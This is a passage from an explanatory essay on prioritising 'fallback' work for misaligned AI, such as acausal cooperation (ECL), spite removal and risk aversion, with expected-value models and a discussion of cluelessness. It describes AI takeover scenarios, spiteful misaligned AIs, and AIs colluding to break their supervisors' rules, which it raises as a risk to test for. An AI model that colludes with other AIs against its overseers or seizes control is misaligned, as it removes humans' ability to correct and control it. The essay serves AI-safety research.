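| Risk aversion | No | No | Only while a takeover could fail | Likely to help | Humans | Choices between payments and gambles |

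ECL is the weakest option on the questions about a large world and decision theory, but it could have far wider effects than most of the alternatives. An AI with a slight concern for humans might save one solar system, while an AI that traded with distant civilisations might affect whole galaxies. Work on valuable successors could have effects on a similar scale, but it is even less certain which changes would be improvements.

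### Which parts of the acausal agenda need acausal reasoning

Someone who thinks ECL is a mistake can still support other parts of the acausal agenda besides removing spite. Giving an AI diminishing returns to resources makes it easier to strike a deal with before a takeover. AIs on Earth can threaten each other too, so surrogate goals and rules against hasty commitments would be useful even if no distant civilisations existed. Better philosophical reasoning in AIs would help humans who keep control of them and want good advice.

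Other parts of the agenda have little value unless acausal reasoning is sound. These include training an AI to favour ECL, making it care about places it can never reach, giving it goals that distant AIs would approve of, keeping it from learning too much about distant civilisations, and researching what those civilisations value.

The purely acausal parts aren't necessarily worse because they depend on more premises. Suppose developers are equally likely to succeed at removing spite and at making an AI favour ECL. Success with ECL matters only if decisions correlate strongly enough across different values, the AI's partners want things we care about, and the AI wouldn't have favoured ECL anyway. If each of these has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, success matters one time in eight. Removing spite matters only if the AI would have been spiteful. If one misaligned AI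 in a hundred would be, removing spite is worth more than ECL only if a spiteful AI would do more than about 12 times as much harm as a cooperative one would do good.

The shared parts can also conflict with the purely acausal ones. Nguyen uses the term "fussiness" for how hard it is to satisfy an agent's preferences. An AI that cares only about itself and its immediate surroundings isn't very fussy, but it also doesn't mind what happens elsewhere, so a distant civilisation has almost nothing to offer it. Developers who try to make an AI less fussy may therefore make one that never trades acausally.

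Risk aversion has a similar problem. Suppose an AI has to choose between 300 planets for certain and a 50% chance of 1,000, and its utility is the square root of the number of planets that serve its goal. If it counts only its own planets, the safe option is worth 17.3 and the gamble 15.8, so it chooses the safe option. But if it counts planets everywhere, and distant AIs with the same goal already have a trillion, a few hundred more barely change the total. Each new planet is then worth almost exactly as much as the last, so the AI chooses the gamble, which yields 500 planets on average.

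An AI that is risk-averse about the whole universe can therefore be as reckless on Earth as one that isn't risk-averse. To get both benefits, developers would have to make the AI cautious about its own resources and give it a separate concern for distant places, which is harder than training either trait alone.

### How Nguyen and Finnveden rank the options

Nguyen's 2024 list has no numbered ranking, but Nguyen does state some preferences in it. If humans keep control, Nguyen's favourites would probably be ways to make humanity and its AIs wiser. If humans lose control, Nguyen isn't sure whether wiser AIs would be better or worse. Nguyen's best guess, which had changed often, was that influencing AIs outside human control is less important than improving futures in which humans keep control.

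Nguyen thinks that preventing spite and making AIs less fussy help most in worlds without human control, ahead of surrogate goals. Making AIs more acausally cooperative seems good to Nguyen whether or not humans control them. But Nguyen would rather make AIs better at reasoning about decision theory than push them towards a particular view, and the later work with Oesterheld and Cooper on conceptual reasoning fits this preference.

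Nguyen's career-planning table, *Many kinds of work one could do to make AI go better* (2024), lists the biggest uncertainty about many kinds of work. For acausal interactions with misaligned AI it is "Is this tractable?", and for near misses it is "Is this a real concern?" Someone studying near misses should therefore first look for a realistic way one could happen, while someone studying acausal cooperation should first look for a change that developers could actually make.

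Nguyen also suggested testing models' attitudes to risk, and expected little resistance because most people would like AIs to be risk-averse. Two years later, there was a dedicated proposal for making AIs risk-averse, along with training experiments, all justified without reference to distant civilisations.

Finnveden's favourite option is to study how training data, prompts and training methods shape an AI's personality, and to find out which traits are easy to influence before choosing which ones to work on. For example, researchers could compare models trained only on zero-sum games with models that also played cooperative ones, or test whether being "nice" goes with being "cooperative" in dilemmas where the two traits favour different choices.

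Some evidence suggests that developers can influence how cooperative their models are. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved similarly when they had to compete or coordinate, but they differed in how much they cooperated, presumably because of how each developer builds its models. Finnveden's method would also let researchers measure spite, risk aversion and attitudes to ECL in the same experiments, so they wouldn't have to commit to one fallback at the start.

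Dickens would give most of this work lower priority. He considers suffering risks, digital minds and several other problems besides alignment, and argues that there is little benefit in working on them now if powerful AI can help us solve them, and little hope of solving them before it arrives if it can't. He leans towards slowing AI down instead, though he is quite uncertain and calls these problems arguably as important as alignment. His argument applies more strongly to the search for valuable successors, which may require a theory of consciousness, than to simple changes to training, since developers can stop rewarding AIs for harming their rivals without first solving any philosophical problem.

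### Preventing suffering or creating good futures

The ranking also depends on a person's values. Finnveden distinguishes people who focus on creating good futures from people who focus on making bad ones less likely, usually by reducing suffering.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover, and 1% of the AIs that take over would be spiteful. One project would halve that 1%. Another, such as making AIs risk-averse, would reduce the chance of a takeover from 20% to 19%. Alice and Bob both score a takeover by a spiteful AI at −100 and a takeover by an indifferent one at 0. Alice scores an aligned future at 100 because it would contain so much good. Bob counts only suffering, expects an aligned future to contain very little, and scores it at 0.

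| | Value of halving the chance of spite | Value of making a takeover less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, who values good futures | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| Bob, who counts only suffering | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Alice should prefer the second project by about ten to one, and Bob should prefer the first by the same margin. Bob would probably also prioritize work on near misses and surrogate goals, since both concern outcomes worse than an indifferent AI. Alice has more reason to consider valuable successors and ECL, which could preserve some of the good that a takeover would otherwise destroy. She would also like the AI to have a slight concern for humans, but only as a way of saving one solar system.

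ECL is harder to rank for Bob. An AI that trades with distant civilisations might reduce suffering there, because many of them may want less of it. But distant agents could also threaten such an AI, and might carry out their threats by causing suffering. CLR, which exists to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, has chosen malicious traits and safer bargaining for its two research agendas. Its *Summer Update 2025* (2025) cautions that many intuitive ways of reducing such risks backfire.

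The two groups still agree on a good deal. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, CLR argues that preventing malicious personalities in AIs probably reduces the risks of both extinction and extreme suffering.

ECL itself may bring them closer. If Bob helps people with Alice's values, that is evidence that distant people like Alice will help those with his. Finnveden thinks his decisions are at least 10% as good evidence about the decisions of people who don't share his values as about those of people who do, which would mean giving their values at least 10% of the weight he gives his own. Adding 10% of Bob's scores to Alice's barely changes her preference. But if Bob adds 10% of Alice's scores to his own, the project on spite is worth 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 to him and the project on takeovers is worth 0.01 + 0.101, also about 0.11, so he should choose whichever he would be better at.

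Finnveden also advises each group to help the other when this takes little sacrifice, and to avoid projects that would greatly harm the other. Someone who rejects ECL could reach the same agreement by talking to the other group, since both groups live on Earth.

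## Estimating how much effort the work deserves

Someone who has picked the best fallback still has to decide how much effort it should get, because the same researchers could work on alignment instead. In March 2024, Soto published a model for comparing the two kinds of work. Most of it replicates unpublished work by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook.

### Soto's model

The model compares three kinds of work. The first, alignment work, makes it more likely that an AI has our values. The second makes an AI more cooperative if it has our values. The third, the only one that is a fallback, makes an AI more cooperative if it doesn't.

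Soto treats every AI as either having roughly our values or not, and as either cooperative or not. He imagines two extremes, one in which bargaining goes as well as possible for agents with our values and one in which it goes as badly as possible. If these are worth B and W to us, and bargaining succeeds a fraction b of the time, the future is worth

U = b × B + (1 − b) × W

For example, if B is 100, W is 20 and b is 0.7, the future is worth 76. Making AIs more cooperative raises b. Soto assumes that this is the only benefit and that a cooperative AI has no value in itself.

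He then works out how much a little more of each kind of work would raise U. For the fallback, the answer is

(B − W) × s × (1 − p) × F/(1 − v) × t

Here p is the probability that our AI has our values, so 1 − p is the probability that the fallback is needed. F is our AI's share of all the resources that AIs control, and v is the share controlled by AIs with our values. If our AI is misaligned, F/(1 − v) is its share of the resources controlled by AIs with other values. The letter s stands for how much b rises as more of those AIs become cooperative, and t for how much a unit of effort raises the chance that our AI, if misaligned, is cooperative.

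F also appears in the formulas for the other two kinds of work, so the ranking doesn't depend on how much of the universe our AI controls. The formula is even simpler if AIs are as likely to deal with those that have other values as with those that share theirs. A larger group then matters more to bargaining, but our AI is a smaller part of it, and the two effects cancel. Soto concludes that developers should try to instill cooperation in whichever kind of AI they are most likely to build. If there is an 80% chance that our AI will have our values, and both kinds of cooperation work are equally tractable, preparing an aligned AI to cooperate is four times as valuable as preparing a misaligned one.

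Alignment work is harder to score because having more AIs with our values would make both extremes better for us but could make bargaining either easier or harder. Soto suggests that raising the share of AIs with our values from 50% to 95% might stabilise bargaining, while raising it from zero to 1% might disrupt it.

He considers B, W and b the least grounded inputs. For instance, W depends on how often agents punish each other, and B depends partly on one's ethics. He also assumes that each unit of effort achieves as much as the last. This may be reasonable for research that could either produce a breakthrough or achieve nothing, but it fails for technical work that needs a minimum number of hours before anyone can use it.

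### Adding correlations to the model

In his second post, Soto adds one correlation between our choice of work and the choices of civilisations that share our values, and another for civilisations that don't.

To do this, he needs to know how many civilisations share our values, which may differ from the number of AIs that do. He assumes that every civilisation has the same chance of aligning its AI, and that misaligned AIs elsewhere are as likely to have our values as AIs in general. If 1% of AIs have our values and each civilisation has a 10% chance of success, about 1.1% of civilisations share our values.

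Choosing one kind of work is also evidence that other civilisations do less of the other kinds. Soto's estimate of how many AIs are aligned already assumes that many civilisations work on alignment, and a civilisation that puts more effort into cooperation has less left for alignment. As a rough correction, he counts each unit of evidence that others do one kind of work as half a unit of evidence against their doing each of the other two.

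Soto finds that small positive correlations dominate the calculation less than he expected, but still decide the result in many cases. He is wary of relying on them because our choice may depend so much on accidents of our history that it gives us little evidence about anyone else's.

Soto also built more complex versions that represent trade, conflict, escalation and running out of resources. In these, strong opinions about some inputs could drastically change the conclusion. One such opinion is a view about how AIs form values that is associated with MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. But with even a modestly wide spread of inputs, he found cooperation work competitive with alignment work.

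The posts don't include the analyses behind that finding, so readers can't see which inputs it depends on. The finding also covers much more than acausal cooperation. Soto's "cooperation work" includes helping AIs on Earth avoid damaging conflicts with each other, which could be valuable even if ECL is a mistake.

### A worked estimate

A simpler calculation shows what the acausal fallback alone would need. It multiplies five inputs, each conditional on the ones before it. The numbers are invented to illustrate how the answer depends on them.

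| Input | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss of control | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the world is large enough and we care about distant parts of it | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance that correlations across values are strong enough to use | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a cooperative disposition helps, minus the chance that it does equal harm | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Size of the gain, as a share of the value of a well-aligned future | 0.05 | 0.3 |
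| **Product** | **0.0006** | **about 0.04** |

The product is the value of going from an AI that certainly lacks the disposition to one that certainly has it, on a scale where going from certain loss of control to certain control is worth 1. With the middle inputs, cooperation work therefore matches alignment work only if the same effort raises the chance of a cooperative disposition about 1,700 times as much as it would raise the chance of keeping control. If a year of alignment work raises the chance of keeping control by 0.001 percentage points, a year of cooperation work has to raise the chance of a cooperative disposition by about 1.7 points. With the favourable inputs, the ratio is about 25, so 0.025 points are enough.

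Such ratios aren't absurd, because so few people work on acausal cooperation. With logarithmic returns, one more person achieves 200 times as much in a field of 5 as in an otherwise similar field of 1,000. The middle inputs require a ratio about eight times as high, and the favourable inputs require one an eighth as high. The next table shows the value of one more acausal-cooperation researcher as a multiple of the value of one more alignment researcher.

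| Advantage of the smaller field | Middle inputs | Favourable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.12 | 8.1 |
| 60 (if there are only 300 alignment researchers) | 0.04 | 2.4 |
| 41 (if the first people to join a field add less than the logarithm implies) | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.4 |

If benefit and harm are equally likely, the fourth input is zero, so the product is zero even with the factor of 200 for a small field. If harm is more likely, the field's small size makes it easier to do damage.

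Someone unsure which column to believe should average the products, weighted by how likely she thinks each column is. If she gives the middle inputs a 90% chance and the favourable ones 10%, the average is about 0.0046, nearly eight times the middle figure. At an advantage of 200, the next researcher would be worth about 0.9 alignment researchers. But she also has to consider that the work could do harm. If she lowers the middle inputs to 80% and gives the other 10% to a loss as large as the favourable column's gain, the average falls to about 0.0005.

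### What the product leaves out

Success at training affects how far a unit of effort shifts the AI's final disposition, so it belongs on the other side of the comparison from the five inputs. If only one in ten trained dispositions survives the AI's later reflection, researchers have to produce an initial shift ten times as large.

The value of the training also depends on what would have happened without it. Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that an improvement lasts only if the better state persists once someone has brought it about and the worse state would otherwise have persisted. Suppose a misaligned AI would have discovered ECL by itself after a thousand years. Training it to favour ECL then gains a thousand years of cooperation, which is very little if the AI lasts for billions.

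The calculation also leaves out the risk that the work makes a loss of control more likely. With the middle inputs, raising the probability of losing control by 0.06 percentage points would cancel the benefit of even complete success at making the AI cooperative.

The estimate also leaves out the value of removing spite, which doesn't depend on ECL. Suppose one misaligned AI in a hundred would be spiteful, and a takeover by a spiteful AI would be as bad as an aligned future would be good. With the same 0.5 for loss of control and 0.2 for benefit minus harm, removing spite is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.001. That is somewhat more than the 0.0006 for ECL, although removing spite matters in far fewer cases.

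Finally, a large world multiplies the value of alignment work too, so the fallback's gain has to be a share of the value of a well-aligned future after that multiplication. Multiplying only the fallback's value by the number of civilisations can make it look arbitrarily important.

### Maximising expected value

The simplest way to use such numbers is to put effort wherever it is expected to do the most good. With logarithmic returns, this means dividing people between the fields in proportion to how valuable and tractable each field is. If the same percentage increase in effort shifts the AI's disposition as much as it shifts the chance of control, a total of 1,005 people would divide like this:

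| Inputs | Share for acausal cooperation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and harm equally likely | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.06% | fewer than 1 |
| 90% middle, 10% favourable | 0.46% | about 5 |
| Favourable | 3.9% | about 39 |

The figure in the third row happens to be close to the number of people who now work on acausal questions at least part of the time. A different assumption about tractability could change the estimates considerably. If the work is only a fifth as tractable as alignment, as Christiano once guessed for building an AI that does what ECL recommends, the estimate is one person with the mixed inputs and about eight with the favourable ones.

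These shares are for everyone together, so a single donor doesn't need to split her money this way. If she thinks the right number is 39 and there are only 5, she should give all of it to acausal cooperation. If she thinks the right number is 1, she should give none.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some people object to letting tiny chances of huge benefits decide what they do. Tarsney examines this worry for longtermism, the view that what we should do depends mainly on effects on the far future. He uses one model in which humans settle space, so that the potential value of civilisation grows with the cube of time, and another in which they stay on Earth. Where the facts are uncertain, he leans towards assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. He finds that longtermism looks robust for someone who maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the facts it depends heavily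 on tiny chances of astronomical benefits.

One response is to ignore any benefit whose probability is below some cutoff. Whether this rules out the fallback depends on which probability is compared with the cutoff. The middle input of 0.2 for benefit minus harm could come from a 60% chance of benefit and a 40% chance of harm. In that case, the probability that the fallback is needed, its premises hold and a cooperative disposition helps is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 3.6%, which few people would consider small enough to ignore.

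The probability that one researcher makes the difference is far smaller. If she raises the chance of a cooperative disposition by one in 10,000, her chance of doing any good is about 3.6 in a million. Suppose an alignment researcher has a 10 in a million chance of preventing a loss of control. Ignoring probabilities below 5 in a million would then rule out the fallback but not alignment work, while ignoring those below 100 in a million would rule out both.

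The rule can therefore imply a share of zero when applied to individuals, even where maximising expected value implies several people. It can also lead the members of a group to refuse work they would accept if they decided together. If a thousand researchers each have a 3.6 in a million chance, their joint chance is about 0.36%, well above either cutoff. It seems better to apply the cutoff to the whole project. The shares in the table then don't change, and the rule excludes only more extreme arguments, such as the claim that any credence in evidential decision theory above zero is enough in an infinite world.

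### Refusing to rank the options

Another objection is that the inputs are too vague to multiply at all. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that nobody who wants to do the most good for everyone, wherever they are, has a justification on those grounds for preferring any action to any other. The argument has three premises:

1. To justify such a preference, a person has to expect that an idealised version of herself, with the same evidence but far greater powers of reasoning, would find that the action had better total consequences.
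2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she can't say what that idealised self would find.
3. Her understanding is that coarse, partly because many of the consequences have never occurred to her.

Suppose a person can only narrow the fourth input to between −0.2 and 0.6. With the other inputs at their middle values, the value of the fallback lies between −0.0006 and 0.0018. According to DiGiovanni, choosing 0.2 because it is in the middle would be arbitrary. A small extra benefit of 0.0001 wouldn't settle whether the value is positive, because the range would still include zero.

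A common reply is that unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether they are good or bad is no reason to think they balance exactly. For instance, learning about one new consequence should change what a person expects of those she hasn't thought of.

Another reply is that people also make everyday decisions without knowing all the consequences. DiGiovanni thinks this ignorance becomes a problem when the ranking of options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks attempts to do good on a cosmic scale have this problem, because we understand the mechanisms poorly and new considerations have often reversed earlier conclusions.

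One commenter on the post says that cluelessness makes no practical difference, because if we are clueless, no other action is better than the one a person already preferred, so she might as well continue. Another objects that cluelessness would also remove her reason for the original preference. A third doubts that risks such as hasty commitments could outweigh the apparent benefits of promoting wisdom and cooperation.

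The argument doesn't favour alignment over the fallback, because both have consequences that nobody has thought of. On impartial grounds, it supports neither a share of zero nor one of 50%. DiGiovanni notes that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us. These probably favour alignment in practice. Someone can work on alignment because she doesn't want an AI to kill the people she knows, but most of the benefits of ECL go to distant strangers. The main exception is the chance that trade would lead an AI to spare us.

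A competition in August 2026 received 76 essays responding to the argument. Aldred (2026) reports in *Results cluelessness critiques competition* that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, awarded several prizes but had not significantly changed their minds, and withheld the largest prize, of up to $50,000.

One of the winning essays suggests that someone with imprecise inputs could still exclude some options by ruling out any action that isn't best under at least one credible set of probabilities. Suppose every credible value for the fallback lies at or below the favourable figure, and alignment is clearly worthwhile. A share of 20% is then always worse than 3.9%, so it would be ruled out, even though nobody can say whether 3.9% is better than nothing. DiGiovanni would presumably deny that alignment is clearly worthwhile on impartial grounds. A judge also worried that being best under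 one set of probabilities is very weak support for an action that may look terrible under another.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed making the comparison a matter of degree. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Suppose an alignment researcher is worth between −1 and 3, and a researcher on acausal cooperation between −2 and 2. The ranges overlap, so someone who requires one option to be better under every credible estimate can't rank the two. Vinding's formula gives (1 − 0)/(2 + 2) = 0.25, a weak preference for alignment. One judge objected that the ends of the ranges are hopelessly fuzzy, so even the degree of preference may be indeterminate.

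### Spreading effort over several views

Someone who gives some credence to each of these views could average the shares of effort they recommend, weighted by probability. If she gives a 70% chance to a view on which the fallback is worthless, 20% to the middle inputs and 10% to the favourable ones, the average is 0.2 × 0.06% + 0.1 × 3.9%, or about 0.4%. That is four people out of 1,005.

She could also divide the people among the views in proportion to their probabilities. About 100 people would then be allocated according to the favourable view, on which 39 people in total should work on acausal cooperation. Nobody is assigned to it under the other views, so all 39 come from this group, and the rest of the group works on alignment. The fallback gets 3.9% of the effort, almost ten times as much as under the first method with the same probabilities.

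The second method protects neglected projects, because support from one view is enough to fund them, but it also protects projects that are harmful according to most views. If the 70% view were that the fallback does serious damage, rather than none, it would make little sense to fund it on the basis of a 10% view without considering the others. The money could instead go to something acceptable under every view, such as removing spite or measuring the effects of training.

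Cluelessness is hard to include in an average. If an option scores 10 on one view, 3 on another and can't be scored on a third, it has no average score. To avoid this problem, DiGiovanni (2025), in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, proposes roughly to find the largest group of views that can together rank two options, and to follow that group's ranking. If the clueless view is the only one that can't rank them, it drops out, and the ranking depends only on the remaining views. The group may include views on which ordinary duties matter more than cosmic consequences, and on those views the fallback would deserve little or no effort.

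### When to do research first

Someone who doubts the inputs to this estimate can also try to narrow their ranges. That research is most useful when its results could change what developers do.

In the middle case, with a 60% chance that a cooperative disposition helps and a 40% chance that it does equal harm, finding out first which it will do raises the net chance of benefit from 0.2 to 0.6. The research adds 0.4, twice what the intervention is worth without it. In the favourable case, with chances of 80% and 20%, the research adds only 0.2 to an intervention already worth 0.6. Whenever the benefit and the harm are the same size, the research adds more than the intervention is worth without it if the chance of harm is more than half the chance of benefit.

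Real studies are sometimes wrong. The next table uses the middle case and assumes that a study is equally reliable whether the disposition helps or harms.

| How often the study is right | Net chance of benefit if developers follow it | Added by the study |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A study that is right 60% of the time adds nothing. If it found that the disposition was harmful, developers who started out at 60 to 40 in favor of benefit would consider benefit and harm equally likely, so following the study would do no better than ignoring it. A study that is right 75% of the time adds a good deal, but less than the 0.2 that the blind intervention is worth.

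Research also has to finish in time. If a perfectly reliable answer has only an even chance of arriving before developers finish training the decisive AI, the research adds 0.2 instead of 0.4.

Four inputs differ between the two columns: the size of the gain by a factor of 6, the balance of benefit and harm by 3, the chance of usable correlations by 2.5 and the large-world premises by 1.5. Because the large-world premises differ least, more astronomy would help very little. The size of the gain matters most, but nobody can observe what distant civilisations would offer an AI. Researchers can, however, test one possible source of harm now, by training copies of a model to reason evidentially and checking whether they become more likely to join each other in breaking their supervisors' rules.

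The value of such research also has an upper limit. Suppose the mixed inputs are right, and 5 people out of 1,005 work on acausal cooperation. If they learned for certain that the favourable inputs were true, 34 people could move over from alignment; if they learned that the middle inputs were true, 4 or 5 could move the other way. With logarithmic returns, knowing which is true would be worth about as much as adding eight alignment researchers. That could justify a few people working on the question, but not fifty.

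Vinding's approach also favours research that refines the estimates and building resources for flexible use later. If research narrowed both ranges in the example of his formula to half-widths of 0.5 without moving their midpoints, the preference for alignment would rise from 0.25 to 1, the point at which the ranges stop overlapping.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* makes a more general case for continuing to investigate. Reasonable judgement can be possible even on a very difficult question, and it is premature to assume that it is impossible before trying. DiGiovanni also sees room for research, even for people who think his argument goes too far. He suggests testing forecasting methods across fields that differ in how often new considerations have overturned earlier conclusions, to see which methods hold up best as such reversals become more common.
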